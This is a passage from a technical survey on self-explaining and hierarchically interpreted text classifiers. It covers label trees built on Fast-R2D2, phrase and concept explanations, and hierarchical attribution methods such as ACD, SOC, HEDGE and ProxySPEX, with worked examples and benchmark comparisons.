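Hu and colleagues' Symbolic-Neural model gives every node of the tree a probability for each of the task's labels, which avoids the need to write a grammar for each task. A short procedure then collects the answer from the tree. It can collect several labels from different phrases, so the model can also handle a spoken command that contains two requests.

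### From a parse tree to an answer

The pretrained parser of Fast-R2D2 supplies one binary tree, and its composer supplies a vector $e_{i,j}$ for the phrase from word $i$ to word $j$. A small network, the MLP, turns each vector into label probabilities for that node $n_{i,j}$:

$$P(\cdot \mid n_{i,j}) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{MLP}(e_{i,j})\big)$$

The options are the task's labels and two empty labels. The non-terminal empty label, $\phi_{NT}$, means that any answer lies further down the tree. The terminal one, $\phi_T$, means that neither this phrase nor anything inside it contributes to the answer. The label tree shows the most probable option at each node. Here is one for an invented command:

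```
                      φNT
                 /           \
      request address         φNT
         /      \            /    \
      find   a garage      φT    navigate
                           and    /    \
                               drive  there
```

The yield function extracts the answer from this tree, starting at the top. When it reaches $\phi_{NT}$, it continues to both children. When it reaches any other label, it goes no further down that branch and collects the label, unless the label is empty. In the example, it collects "request address" on the left, nothing at "and", and "navigate" at "drive there".

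This design assumes that a constituent has at most one label. Hu and colleagues concede that this sometimes fails, as with the film title "Titanic", which could be labeled as both a disaster film and a love story. They also leave out nested labels, such as an opinion inside a phrase about a product feature, but explain how to add them.

For the running review, a good label tree would look like this:

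```
             positive
           /          \
      negative       positive
       /    \         /    \
     φNT  positive  φNT  positive
     not   funny    but   moving
```

As in a sentiment tree, nothing marks "not" as a negator. The yield function also stops at the top node, so the label on "not funny" doesn't affect the answer. The vector for "not funny" does affect it, because the composer used that vector to build the one for the whole review. The lower labels therefore only classify intermediate vectors, whereas in the semantic tree each label determines the next.

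### The probability of collecting a label

The training data don't show which phrase each label belongs to, so training has to add up the probabilities of all the label trees that yield the right answer. With two task labels and two empty ones, the seven nodes of the review in our running example have $4^7$, or 16,384, possible label trees. Jiang and colleagues' model sums over bracketings as well as labels, but here the parser has already fixed the bracketing, so the sum takes much less computation.

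Let $Y^l_{i,j}$ be the probability of collecting label $l$ when the yield function starts at node $n_{i,j}$. There are two ways to collect it. The node may have the label $l$ itself, or it may have $\phi_{NT}$ and at least one of its children may yield $l$. The chance that neither child does is the product of their separate chances of failing, which gives

$$Y^l_{i,j} = P(l \mid n_{i,j}) + P(\phi_{NT} \mid n_{i,j})\,\big(1 - (1 - Y^l_{i,k})(1 - Y^l_{k+1,j})\big)$$

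where $k$ is the last word of the left child. For a single word, $Y^l$ is just the probability of that label. One pass from the words to the top computes the result, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the sentence.

Suppose the top node of the running review has a probability of 0.2 for "positive" and 0.6 for $\phi_{NT}$. "But moving" yields "positive" with a probability of 0.9, and "not funny" does so with a probability of 0.1. Then

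$$Y^{\text{positive}} = 0.2 + 0.6 \times (1 - 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.746$$

The loss rewards a model for collecting every correct label and no wrong one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\sum_{l \in \mathcal{T}} \log Y^l \;-\; \log\big(1 - Y^{\mathcal{O}}\big)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of correct labels, and both $Y$ terms are for the top node. $Y^{\mathcal{O}}$ is the probability of collecting at least one wrong label, and it follows the same recursion with the probabilities of all wrong labels added together. The paper's formal definition of $\mathcal{O}$ also includes the empty labels, which must be a slip, since it would count $\phi_{NT}$ twice and could push the "probability" above 1.

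In the same example, suppose the top node has probability 0.1 for "negative", and "not funny" and "but moving" yield "negative" with probabilities 0.8 and 0.05. The probability of collecting "negative", the wrong label, is 0.1 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.586. The loss is then −log 0.746 − log 0.414 = 1.17. If the top node instead had 0.9 for "positive", 0.03 for "negative" and 0.05 for $\phi_{NT}$, the loss would fall to 0.13.

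So when the two halves of a review have conflicting labels, training favours a label at the top. This also affects the explanation, because the loss reaches the lower nodes only through the factor $P(\phi_{NT})$. Once that factor has shrunk to 0.05, this review provides almost no training signal for the label on "not funny". That label then depends on what the MLP has learned from other sentences, which carries over because the MLP uses the same weights at every node.

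Film reviews labelled with only two classes also give the model no examples of neutral text. To produce readable trees for these reviews, Hu and colleagues added random sentences from Wikipedia and trained the model to predict $\phi_{NT}$ at every node in those sentences. In one of the resulting trees, the polarity reverses at "never".

The same method can be adapted to grammatical errors. For CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English, the adaptation replaced "acceptable" with the empty label, so only errors had a label. Some of the trees then located the incomplete phrase in a faulty sentence.

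### Several labels in one sentence

When a sentence has several correct labels, an exact calculation has to track which labels come from which child. Each label can come from the left child, the right child or both, so three labels can be distributed in 27 ways, and each additional label triples that number. Hu and colleagues instead compute $Y^l$ separately for each label and multiply the results, as if the labels were independent.

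The labels aren't quite independent, because a node can have only one. Suppose a node has a probability of 0.5 for each of two labels and none for $\phi_{NT}$. It can never yield both labels, but multiplying their probabilities gives 0.25. Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary multi-label classifiers assume more, because they also treat all the wrong labels as independent of each other, while $Y^{\mathcal{O}}$ covers them together. The approximation also seems harmless in practice. Hu and colleagues trained an exact version on the four datasets with multi-label sentences, and with the better of their two encoders it was never more accurate than the approximation.

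An optional constraint stops two separate phrases from both supplying the same label. It replaces "at least one child" with "exactly one child":

$$Y^l_{i,j} = P(l \mid n_{i,j}) + P(\phi_{NT} \mid n_{i,j})\,\big(Y^l_{i,k}(1 - Y^l_{k+1,j}) + Y^l_{k+1,j}(1 - Y^l_{i,k})\big)$$

In the worked example, the constraint lowers the bracket from 0.91 to 0.82 and the result from 0.746 to 0.692. It makes sense for a command with one destination, but it suits sentiment less well because a phrase like "funny and moving" has two positive parts. If each part yields "positive" with probability 0.9, the bracket falls from 0.99 to 0.18, and the model can hardly predict "positive" without putting that label on the whole phrase.

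### Adding context to each phrase

In the basic model, the vector for a phrase depends only on the words in that phrase. This makes the label on "not funny" easy to interpret, since those two words get the same label in any review. But a short phrase may not contain enough information to determine the right label. For example, "the second one" could refer to an address, an appointment or a route.

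Hu and colleagues therefore add an optional top-down encoder, a two-layer Transformer that sends information from the top of the tree back to the words:

$$[\,\cdot\,,\, e'_{i,k},\, e'_{k+1,j}] = f'\big([e'_{i,j},\, e_{i,k},\, e_{k+1,j}]\big)$$

It takes the parent's new vector $e'_{i,j}$ and the children's old vectors, and returns new vectors for the children. The dot stands for an output that the model discards. The MLP then labels the new vectors instead of the old ones.

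This raised the F1 score on navigation commands from 88.18 to 90.82 and on scheduling commands from 91.94 to 93.47. About a quarter of the sentences in these two datasets have more than one label. On the other datasets the effect was small, and on film reviews it was slightly negative. Consistent with these scores, the label trees that Hu and colleagues inspected showed the basic model failing on commands with several requests.

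With the top-down encoder, however, a label no longer describes the phrase alone. The vector for "not funny" also contains information from "but moving", so the phrase could be labeled "positive" because the review as a whole is positive. A reader can't tell from the tree whether a label reflects the phrase or the rest of the sentence. *Augmenting Transformers with Recursively Composed Multi-grained Representations* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) goes further, with a model that repeatedly combines information from inside and outside each phrase before passing the results to ordinary attention layers, so every phrase vector reflects its context.

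### Accuracy against BERT

For a fair comparison, Hu and colleagues pretrained BERT on the same Wikipedia text as their own model. They tested both on film reviews (SST-2), acceptability judgements (CoLA), commands to a voice assistant (SNIPS), questions about flights (ATIS) and the three parts of StanfordLU, a collection of requests to an in-car assistant. The figures are accuracy for SST-2, Matthews correlation for CoLA, where guessing would score about 0, and F1 for the rest:

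| Dataset | BERT | Top vector only | Label tree | Label tree, top-down encoder | Label tree, supervised parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.54 | 89.96 | 89.91 | 89.45 | 88.19 |
| CoLA | 34.99 | 36.31 | 35.02 | 36.49 | 21.49 |
| SNIPS | 98.86 | 99.00 | 98.86 | 99.14 | 98.93 |
| ATIS | 98.56 | 98.11 | 98.78 | 98.50 | 95.77 |
| Navigation | 89.25 | 89.25 | 88.18 | 90.82 | 88.94 |
| Scheduling | 94.14 | 93.68 | 91.94 | 93.47 | 86.95 |
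| Weather | 96.98 | 96.70 | 97.43 | 97.21 | 96.50 |

"Top vector only" is Fast-R2D2 with an ordinary classifier on the vector for the whole sentence. The label tree has no consistent advantage over this model or BERT, but it loses little accuracy and has only about half of BERT's parameters. The scores are averages of the best development-set results from four random starting points, so they are probably a little high for every model. This BERT also had far less pretraining than the public version, and the experiment doesn't show whether the label tree would remain competitive at a larger scale.

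The yield function seems to help with multi-label sentences. Another baseline kept the same phrases but combined their predictions with attention weights, ignoring which phrases contain others. It scored 84.21 on navigation and 89.66 on scheduling, below both versions of the label tree.

The last column shows results with the self-taught parser replaced by one trained on trees drawn by linguists. This version did worse than the basic label tree on five of the seven datasets, and much worse on CoLA and scheduling. For CoLA, Hu and colleagues point out that many sentences contain errors unlike anything in the supervised parser's training data. Their own parser can adapt because it keeps learning from the raw text of the task. They also suspect that the composer had adapted to its own parser's trees during pretraining. If so, the comparison mainly shows that a composer works best with the kind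 of trees it was trained on, and is not evidence that the self-taught trees describe English better.

The main stated limitation concerns labels that always occur together. Almost every flight question in ATIS has both a departure city and a destination. If the model swapped the two cities' labels in every sentence, the set of labels and the loss would stay the same, so the classification would be perfect even though the explanation was wrong. To learn which phrase has which label, the model needs sentences where one label occurs without the other.

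### Phrases without a latent tree

Several other classifiers use phrases as explanations but don't learn to build a tree. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) takes its phrases from an external parser. Its model starts from a pretrained encoder such as RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, and predicts the class from the encoder's summary vector in the usual way. Two extra layers produce the explanation.

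The local layer scores each phrase in the sentence. It averages the word vectors in phrase $j$ to get $u_j$, compares this with the summary vector $u_S$, and computes

$$s_j = \text{softmax}\big(W(g(u_j) - g(u_S)) + b\big), \qquad r_j = p_c - s_{j,c}$$

where $g$ sets negative entries to zero, $p_c$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$, and $s_{j,c}$ is supposed to be its probability without the phrase. The score $r_j$ is thus a kind of erasure score for phrases. However, the model subtracts vectors instead of deleting the phrase and running again, and the encoder has already mixed information from the other words into $u_j$. The global layer retrieves the phrases from the training data whose vectors are closest to $u_S$. During training, both layers also have to predict the correct class.

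Rajagopal and colleagues' method has the advantage of working with strong encoders. Using RoBERTa, accuracy on SST-2 was 95.1 per cent with the extra layers and 94.8 per cent without them. Results on the other four datasets stayed level or improved slightly.

Fourteen graduate students in computer science judged explanations for 50 film-review sentences. They found that SelfExplain justified the predictions 32 per cent better and was 29 per cent easier to understand than a word-saliency method and a method that retrieves influential training examples, and they trusted it more. These judgements measure plausibility. In a more demanding test, three people predicted the model's output for 16 examples, and the explanations improved their success by an average of 22 per cent, though 16 examples are too few for this figure to be reliable.

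Some retrieved phrases are unhelpful. For the review "very bad", the model retrieved "held my interest", and for "nervous breakdowns are not entertaining" it retrieved "mesmerizing portrait". Yet a separate classifier that received only the retrieved phrases reached 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the full text. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the phrases help to disambiguate the text. Another possibility is that the choice of phrases reveals the first model's prediction, much as a selector's choice of words can reveal the label. The first model predicts the class from the summary vector, so the class doesn't depend on the phrase scores.

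Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Granular Text Encoding for Self-Explaining Categorization*, use every run of up to seven adjacent words, without a parser. For the running review, these runs correspond to all ten cells of the chart that Maillard and colleagues' model fills, so both "not funny" and "funny but" are kept. A TreeLSTM builds longer runs from shorter ones, and attention weights determine how much each run contributes to the prediction. As in the basic label-tree model, a phrase's vector depends only on the words in the phrase, so highlighting the phrase shows exactly which words went into its vector.

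Wang and colleagues sorted medical abstracts into five disease categories. Accuracy was 63.8 per cent with only the phrases from a parse tree. With all runs of words, it was 64.6 per cent when the TreeLSTM built them from left to right and 65.2 per cent when it combined both directions. A different arrangement of the same runs reached only 63.7 per cent, so adding phrases doesn't always improve accuracy. In one abstract, the model gave high weights to "spontaneous extradural spinal hematoma" and "spinal arteriovenous malformation" as evidence for a disease of the nervous system. This task mostly requires finding the right terms, which may be why they could discard the tree without losing accuracy. Their explanation can contain overlapping phrases, and it doesn't show how one phrase changes another.

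### Topics and concepts

A parse tree covers one sentence, but many reviews are longer. Yan, Gui and He (2022), in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, describe HINT, which explains a whole document through its topics. For each sentence, HINT computes one vector for class information and one for the topic. It mixes the class vectors of sentences with similar topics and averages the results to classify the document. The explanation shows important words, the topic and polarity of each sentence, and which sentences belong together. For a film review that complains about the acting and script but praises the Pink Floyd soundtrack, it separates the two subjects and shows that the complaints dominate.

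HINT was 89.11 per cent accurate on long film reviews from IMDB, compared with 87.59 per cent for BERT, and 95.38 per cent accurate on news articles, compared with 94.28. Three evaluators rated its explanations for 100 texts above those of two attention- or mask-based models. They scored it 4.28 out of 5 for "faithfulness", on a scale starting at 1, and the better of the other two 4.06. But people can't observe how a model reached its prediction, so this score too is closer to a measure of plausibility, and the evaluators agreed only moderately. HINT explains how sentences combine, but because Yan and colleagues gave up trees inside sentences, it can't explain how "not" changes "funny".

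More recent classifiers replace phrase labels with concepts, which are learned features that can recur in many texts. *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLARITY, which selects a continuous span of text, turns it into a list of concept strengths, and predicts the class from that list. A user can set one concept to 0 or 1 and see how the prediction changes, which the label tree doesn't directly offer. With DistilBERT, a small encoder, CLARITY averaged 90.9 per cent accuracy on five datasets, compared with 91.2 per cent for BERT.

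The prediction may depend on more than the selected span and its concepts. The encoder processes the complete text before the model selects the span, so the selected vectors also carry information from the other words. The design also allows a connection that bypasses the concepts. The concepts themselves lack clear meanings. Bailleux and colleagues found that they tended to be active together, and one of them, Concept 12, was highly active for every aspect of restaurant reviews, perhaps because it tracked sentiment in general. Training could take up to 3.5 times as long.

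Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, try to make the concepts understandable during training. In their model, ECO-Concept, 20 concepts compete for the words of a text. The model adds up each concept's attention $t_m$ over all the words and predicts the class from a weighted sum of these totals:

$$\hat{y} = Wt$$

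A large language model then describes each concept from examples, and a second model uses the description to mark the matching words in new texts. If the marked words differ from those the concept actually attends to, a loss pushes the concept towards the description.

ECO-Concept matched or slightly beat an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets, and it was more accurate than SelfExplain on all of them, with 94.1 against 92.5 per cent on news, for example. Sun and colleagues also asked people to predict the model's output. With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 80.8 to 98.3 per cent on beer reviews and from 70.8 to 86.7 per cent on news. A post-hoc concept method raised it to 96.7 per cent on beer reviews and 83.3 per cent on news, so most of the benefit didn't require a self-explaining classifier. Between 15 and 40 per cent of ECO-Concept's concepts, depending on the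 dataset, still had no clear meaning.

The weighted sum makes the last step easy to check, since each concept's contribution is a single product. It also prevents one concept from reversing another's contribution at that step. For "not funny but moving", the encoder would have to process the negation before the words reached the concepts, and the explanation would show only the result.

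## Can a tree be extracted from an ordinary classifier after training?

Only a classifier designed to build a label tree or a semantic tree can provide one. Most classifiers in use are ordinary networks, but hierarchical attribution methods can produce trees for them after training, without changing them. These methods extend feature attribution from words to phrases. Each needs a way to score phrases and a way to choose which ones go into the tree.

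### How much two words interact

Single-word scores hide the interaction between words. For any two words or phrases $a$ and $b$, it is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I(a, b) = f(\{a, b\}) - f(\{a\}) - f(\{b\}) + f(\varnothing)$$

Here $f(\varnothing)$ is the classifier's output for an empty text. The invented classifier, which gave 0 for "not", +2 for "funny" and −2 for "not funny", had an interaction of −4. An interaction of zero would mean that the combined effect is the sum of the two separate effects.

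A negative interaction can occur without negation. If "funny" and "moving" each gave +2 and together gave +3, their interaction would be −1 because the second compliment added less than it would have alone. To recognize a reversal, a reader also needs the scores of the phrase and its parts, which a tree with a score on every node provides.

In a longer text, the interaction can also depend on the other words. HEDGE, the method of Chen and colleagues, therefore averages it over selections $S$ of the other phrases:

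$$\phi(a, b) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(P - |S| - 1)!}{P!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{a, b\}) - f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S \cup \{b\}) + f(S)\big]$$

$P$ is the number of phrases before the split that separates $a$ from $b$, and the weights work like those of Shapley values. The number of selections doubles with every extra phrase, so in practice HEDGE uses only the nearest neighbours of $a$ and $b$.

### Three ways to score a phrase

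Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition, or ACD. Its score comes from following a phrase's contribution through the network. At each layer, ACD splits every number into a part $\beta$ that comes from the phrase and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. Where the layer multiplies by weights and adds a constant, both parts get the same weights, and ACD divides the constant between them in proportion to their size. Where the layer replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU, the rule is

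$$\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \text{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta)$$

If $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is −3, the unit outputs 0, and ACD splits this into 2 from the phrase and −2 from the rest. The phrase's score is its part of the final output.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that this score still depends on the words outside the phrase, for example through the division of the constants. A comparison of "not funny" with its parts requires a score for "funny" that "not" hasn't already influenced. Their method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), replaces the surrounding words with other words that a language model finds likely there, and averages the effect of blanking out the phrase:

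$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[s(p, c_k) - s(\text{blank}, c_k)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's output and $c_k$ is one of $K$ sampled contexts. To score "not funny", SOC might replace "but moving" with "or original" and then with "but short", each time measuring how much the output changes when it removes "not funny". Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and replaced 10 words around each phrase.

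HEDGE has the simplest score. It gives the classifier the phrase alone, with padding in place of the other words. The score is the output for the predicted class minus the highest output for any other class. This takes one run of the classifier per phrase, but the padded input is unlike the whole reviews the network was trained on.

### Growing, splitting or borrowing the tree

ACD builds its tree from the bottom up. It starts with single words and considers extending each selected phrase by one neighbouring word. An extension's priority is the new phrase's score minus the old one's, and ACD keeps the highest-priority extensions until it has covered the sentence. In "not very good", it first extends "good" to "very good", which is strongly positive, and then adds "not", which makes the phrase negative.

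This change in score includes both the interaction between the words and the effect of the added word by itself. With the invented outputs as scores, extending "funny" to "not funny" changes the score by −4, but extending "not" to "not funny" changes it by only −2, even though the two words interact equally in both cases.

HEDGE works from the top down, always cutting where the interaction is weakest. For the running review, suppose that the same classifier gives +1.5 for the whole text, +3.5 for "but moving", +3 for "moving", −2 for "not funny but" and +5.5 for "funny but moving". The first split has three options:

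| Split | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| not / funny but moving | 1.5 − 0 − 5.5 + 0 | −4 |
| not funny / but moving | 1.5 + 2 − 3.5 + 0 | 0 |
| not funny but / moving | 1.5 + 2 − 3 + 0 | 0.5 |

The middle option has the weakest interaction. "But" and "moving" have an interaction of 0.5, compared with −4 for "not" and "funny", so HEDGE separates them next and leaves the negation until last:

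```
not funny but moving +1.5
not funny -2         |  but moving +3.5
not funny -2         |  but 0  |  moving +3
not 0  |  funny +2   |  but 0  |  moving +3
```

This example compares the absolute values of the interactions. The published formula takes the minimum signed value, which would select −4 and separate "not" from the phrase it negates. Chen and colleagues describe splitting at the weakest interaction, so they presumably mean the minimum absolute value.

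They also tried merging phrases from the bottom up and got worse results. In "a waste of good performance", merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the tree. They explain that merging starts with many small pieces, so the errors in estimating interactions are larger at the bottom, and each bad merge affects later ones.

SOC doesn't build a tree, so for film reviews Jin and colleagues attached its scores to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank's parse trees, and for another task they used ACD's clustering.

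Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, also use a conventional parser, but compute interactions instead of phrase scores. They run the classifier on the words of each node and look for the word values $\psi_i$ that best add up to the outputs:

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{S \in \text{tree}} \Big[f(S) - f(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i\Big]^2$$

The sum includes only groups of words that are nodes of the tree. A node's interaction is how much the best values change when the calculation includes that node, with all larger phrases containing it left out.

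Without the node for "not funny", the best values are 0 for "not" and 2 for "funny". With the node, the values have to fit three outputs, 0, 2 and −2, and they become −1.33 and 0.67. Each value falls by 1.33, so the signed interaction score is −2.67. For any pair of words, this score is two-thirds of the interaction defined above.

Using a parser ensures that the phrases look sensible. But if a classifier learned to treat "funny but" as a unit, LS-Tree would have no node for it.

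### What the tests measured

The automatic tests of HEDGE mostly measured its word scores. Chen and colleagues deleted the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. With BERT on film-review sentences, the probability fell by 0.479 for HEDGE, 0.464 for plain erasure and 0.134 for LIME. On longer reviews, it fell by 0.411 for HEDGE and 0.335 for erasure. The word scores came from the bottom level of HEDGE's hierarchy, where the units are single words, as in the other methods, so these results don't show whether HEDGE grouped the words correctly at higher levels.

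Chen and colleagues also tested phrases by taking the highest-scoring phrase in each text and scattering its words at random positions in the rest of the text. On film-review sentences, this lowered an LSTM's probability for its prediction by 0.020 for HEDGE's phrases and 0.015 for ACD's. With BERT and HEDGE, the fall was 0.124, so BERT depended more on the words staying together. They didn't scatter randomly chosen phrases for comparison, so some of the fall may come from the disrupted word order alone.

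Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores with the polarity ratings in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their classifiers had not trained on the phrase ratings. The correlations were:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Word scores from gradients and Shapley values | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Output for the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Erasure | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |

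SOC performs much better than ACD, but only slightly better than a method that scores words and treats their effects as additive. For the LSTM, giving the classifier the phrase alone worked just as well. The comparison also measures plausibility, so if a classifier handled negation badly, a faithful score for "not funny" would disagree with people's ratings.

Singh and colleagues showed eleven graduate students explanations of predictions from two LSTMs and asked which model was more accurate. One had an accuracy of 85.8 per cent, and the other, a copy with a quarter of its weights shuffled, had an accuracy of 79.8 per cent. On film reviews, students did best with ACD, but its lead over contextual decomposition without a hierarchy was not statistically significant, so the tree itself may not have helped. The students also ranked ACD highest for how much it made them trust a prediction, and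 that difference was significant. But the ranking task included only correct predictions, so it didn't test whether ACD would also make people trust wrong ones.

When Jin and colleagues repeated the ranking with BERT, people preferred SOC to both ACD and the word scores. The explanations did not change the classifier's predictions, so a higher ranking shows only that people found the explanation more convincing.

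Chen and colleagues asked nine online workers to guess an LSTM's predictions for 100 long film reviews. The guesses were right 89 per cent of the time with HEDGE, 85 per cent with LIME, 82 per cent with erasure and 68 per cent with ACD. But the workers saw only the highest-scoring word or phrase, up to five words long, and not the tree. With BERT as the classifier, HEDGE's figure fell to 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another possible reason is that BERT relies more on context, which HEDGE removes when it scores a phrase.

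These studies provide better evidence for scoring phrases than for arranging them in a tree. The best argument for the tree comes from individual cases. In an example from Chen and colleagues, BERT correctly classified a positive review containing "not a bad", but an LSTM didn't. HEDGE separated "not a bad" as a positive phrase at the first step of BERT's tree, whereas the LSTM's tree showed no interaction between "not" and "bad", and "bad" made the prediction more negative. Singh and colleagues found an LSTM that correctly scored one half of a sentence as positive and the other as negative but went wrong when it combined them, an error that a list of word scores wouldn't have located.

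LS-Tree also shows how classifiers handle "not" and "but" across whole datasets. On film-review sentences, BERT's interaction score was 2.1 times its average for all nodes at the node directly above "but", and 1.7 times the average at the node directly above "not". A linear classifier scored zero at both, as it should, because it only counts words. In the review "Funny but perilously slight", BERT's strongest interaction was at the node joining "Funny" to the rest of the review.

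But "not" also had a score of its own, 4.4 times BERT's average. Chen and Jordan suggest this is because "not" occurs more often in one class than the other. BERT therefore seems to combine the two invented classifiers from the Shapley example, partly reversing the effect of the phrase after "not" and also treating "not" as a negative word.

### Interactions among hundreds of words

Trees like HEDGE's only contain groups of adjacent words. *PE* (2024) criticizes HEDGE for neglecting interactions between non-adjacent words, and reports that a later method, HE, loosens this restriction but is slow. Checking every possible group isn't feasible, because a 300-word review has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three.

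*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds on SPEX, an earlier method that finds the few large interactions without checking every group. For a text with 100 parts, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions among up to five parts, which takes a lot of computation with a large language model. Butler and colleagues noticed that interactions are often hierarchical, meaning a strong interaction among three words usually comes with strong interactions among pairs of those words.

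They measured this using Fourier coefficients, a rescaled kind of interaction:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

$T$ is the group of words, $n$ is the number of words, and $S$ runs over every selection of words the model could receive. When the whole input is "not funny", the pair has a coefficient of −4/4 = −1, "not" has 1 and "funny" has 0. Removing one word from the pair therefore leaves a group with a non-zero coefficient in one of two cases, a rate of 50 per cent. Among the strongest interactions in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, the average rate was over 80 per cent.

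ProxySPEX exploits this by masking random words, running the model on each masked text and fitting gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are collections of small decision trees, unrelated to parse trees, that learn nested interactions well. ProxySPEX then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest, about 200 in the main examples. It predicted the model's outputs on masked texts as well as SPEX did, with about a tenth of the model runs. Its predictions were 15 to 25 per cent better than those from scores for single parts.

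Butler and colleagues describe the hierarchy as a property of large language models, but they measured it in DistilBERT, a small encoder, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They also showed that ProxySPEX explains the outputs of eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 models better than single scores do, but this is less direct evidence of the hierarchy.

"Hierarchical" also has a weaker meaning here than in a parse tree, because the groups can overlap and their words don't have to be adjacent. For example, a classifier could have strong interactions between "not" and "funny" and between "funny" and "moving". Both pairs would satisfy the measure, but no parse tree could have both as constituents.

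### A summary of the classifier or a step inside it

An extracted tree summarizes how a classifier's outputs respond to changes in its input, or how the numbers inside it relate to each other, whereas a latent tree is a step in the computation. In Choi and colleagues' model, the composer merges "not" with "funny" because the tree groups them. A different tree would give the composer different vectors to combine, though this might not change the model's prediction. HEDGE runs after an ordinary classifier has made its prediction, so splitting the text elsewhere would not change that prediction.

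A tree extracted after training can be an accurate and useful summary of a classifier, but the same classifier can have several such summaries. Chen and colleagues give the example of an LSTM that misclassified a negative review as positive. In HEDGE's tree, "bravura exercise" turned "in emptiness" positive, which would explain the error. ACD's tree for the same prediction gave "bravura" and "emptiness" different polarities than HEDGE's did and showed no such reversal. Chen and colleagues consider HEDGE's tree correct, but nothing in the LSTM shows that it used either tree. If a latent-tree model uses a single tree, there is at least a definite answer about which tree it used.

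A tree extracted from an ordinary transformer would be closer to a latent parse tree if the transformer also combined words along a tree. Hierarchical attribution can't show whether it does, since many different computations can produce the same outputs.

### Tree computation on artificial languages

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, start from a property that the basic label-tree model shares with any other bottom-up tree computation: the vector for "not funny" is the same in every review. They therefore compute each phrase's vector twice, once normally and once with attention to all other words blocked, and measure the distance $d$ between the results. The tree projection is the tree with the smallest total distance:

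$$\hat{T}(x) = \arg\min_{T} \sum_{p \in T} d\big(v_p,\, \tilde{v}_p\big)$$

Here $v_p$ is the ordinary vector for phrase $p$ and $\tilde{v}_p$ is its vector without context. Suppose the distances are 0.10 for "not funny", 0.15 for "but moving" and 0.40 for "funny but moving". Then the total is 0.25 for [[not funny] [but moving]] and 0.55 for [not [funny [but moving]]]. These totals leave out the single words and the whole review, which are in every tree. Murty and colleagues prove that the total distance is an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured imitation of the network. They measure how tree-like a network is by how far the best tree's total falls below the average for random trees.

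Murty and colleagues trained eight transformers on three tasks that turn a sentence into another sequence, such as a logical formula. Two of the tasks used artificial languages, and in both the networks became more tree-like during training and their trees came closer to the correct ones. On one of these two tasks, the projection found better trees than a separate network trained to predict the correct trees from the vectors. The method still depends partly on the correct trees, because Murty and colleagues allow some context in the lower layers and chose how many layers to treat this way by checking which setting gave the best trees.

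The training task also mattered. When Murty and colleagues trained encoders to predict hidden words instead, as in BERT's pretraining, the trees didn't improve during training. The datasets were small, so this result may not apply to BERT itself.

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies a task very similar to learning a tree from sentence labels. The sentences come from artificial grammars with random rules, in which each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below. The network must name the symbol at the root from the sentence alone, without ever seeing the tree, whose shape varies between sentences.

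They first devised an algorithm that can learn this task. If two neighbouring words often have the same parent, the pair will be correlated with the root label, and different pairs with the same parent will have similar correlations. The algorithm groups pairs and triples by these correlations, treats each group as a new symbol, and repeats the process one level up. From this they predicted how many training examples a network would need:

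$$P^* \simeq \left(\frac{p_2^2}{2}\right)^{1-L} v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}$$

The grammar has $L$ levels and $v$ symbols per level. Each symbol has $m_2$ two-part rules and $m_3$ three-part rules, and $p_2$ is the probability of a two-part split. In one series of experiments with three levels, the number of examples needed should grow as $v^5$, so doubling the number of symbols should multiply it by 32. The learning curves of convolutional networks followed this prediction closely. In another series, the prediction was $v^2$, and the learning curves of transformers also followed it closely.

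This is indirect evidence for parsing. Parley and colleagues argue that a network that didn't reconstruct the tree would need far more examples, but they only conjecture that networks use a mechanism like their algorithm's. Building the tree into the design also helped in the experiments. On three-level grammars, a network with separate components for two-part and three-part rules needed far fewer examples than a transformer.

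Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, examined the internal vectors of transformers trained to predict the last word of sentences from the same kind of grammar. The best possible method for this task is the inside-outside algorithm, which adds a second pass to the inside algorithm of Jiang and colleagues' classifier. This outside pass uses the context around each phrase to rule out some of the symbols that the inside pass found for it.

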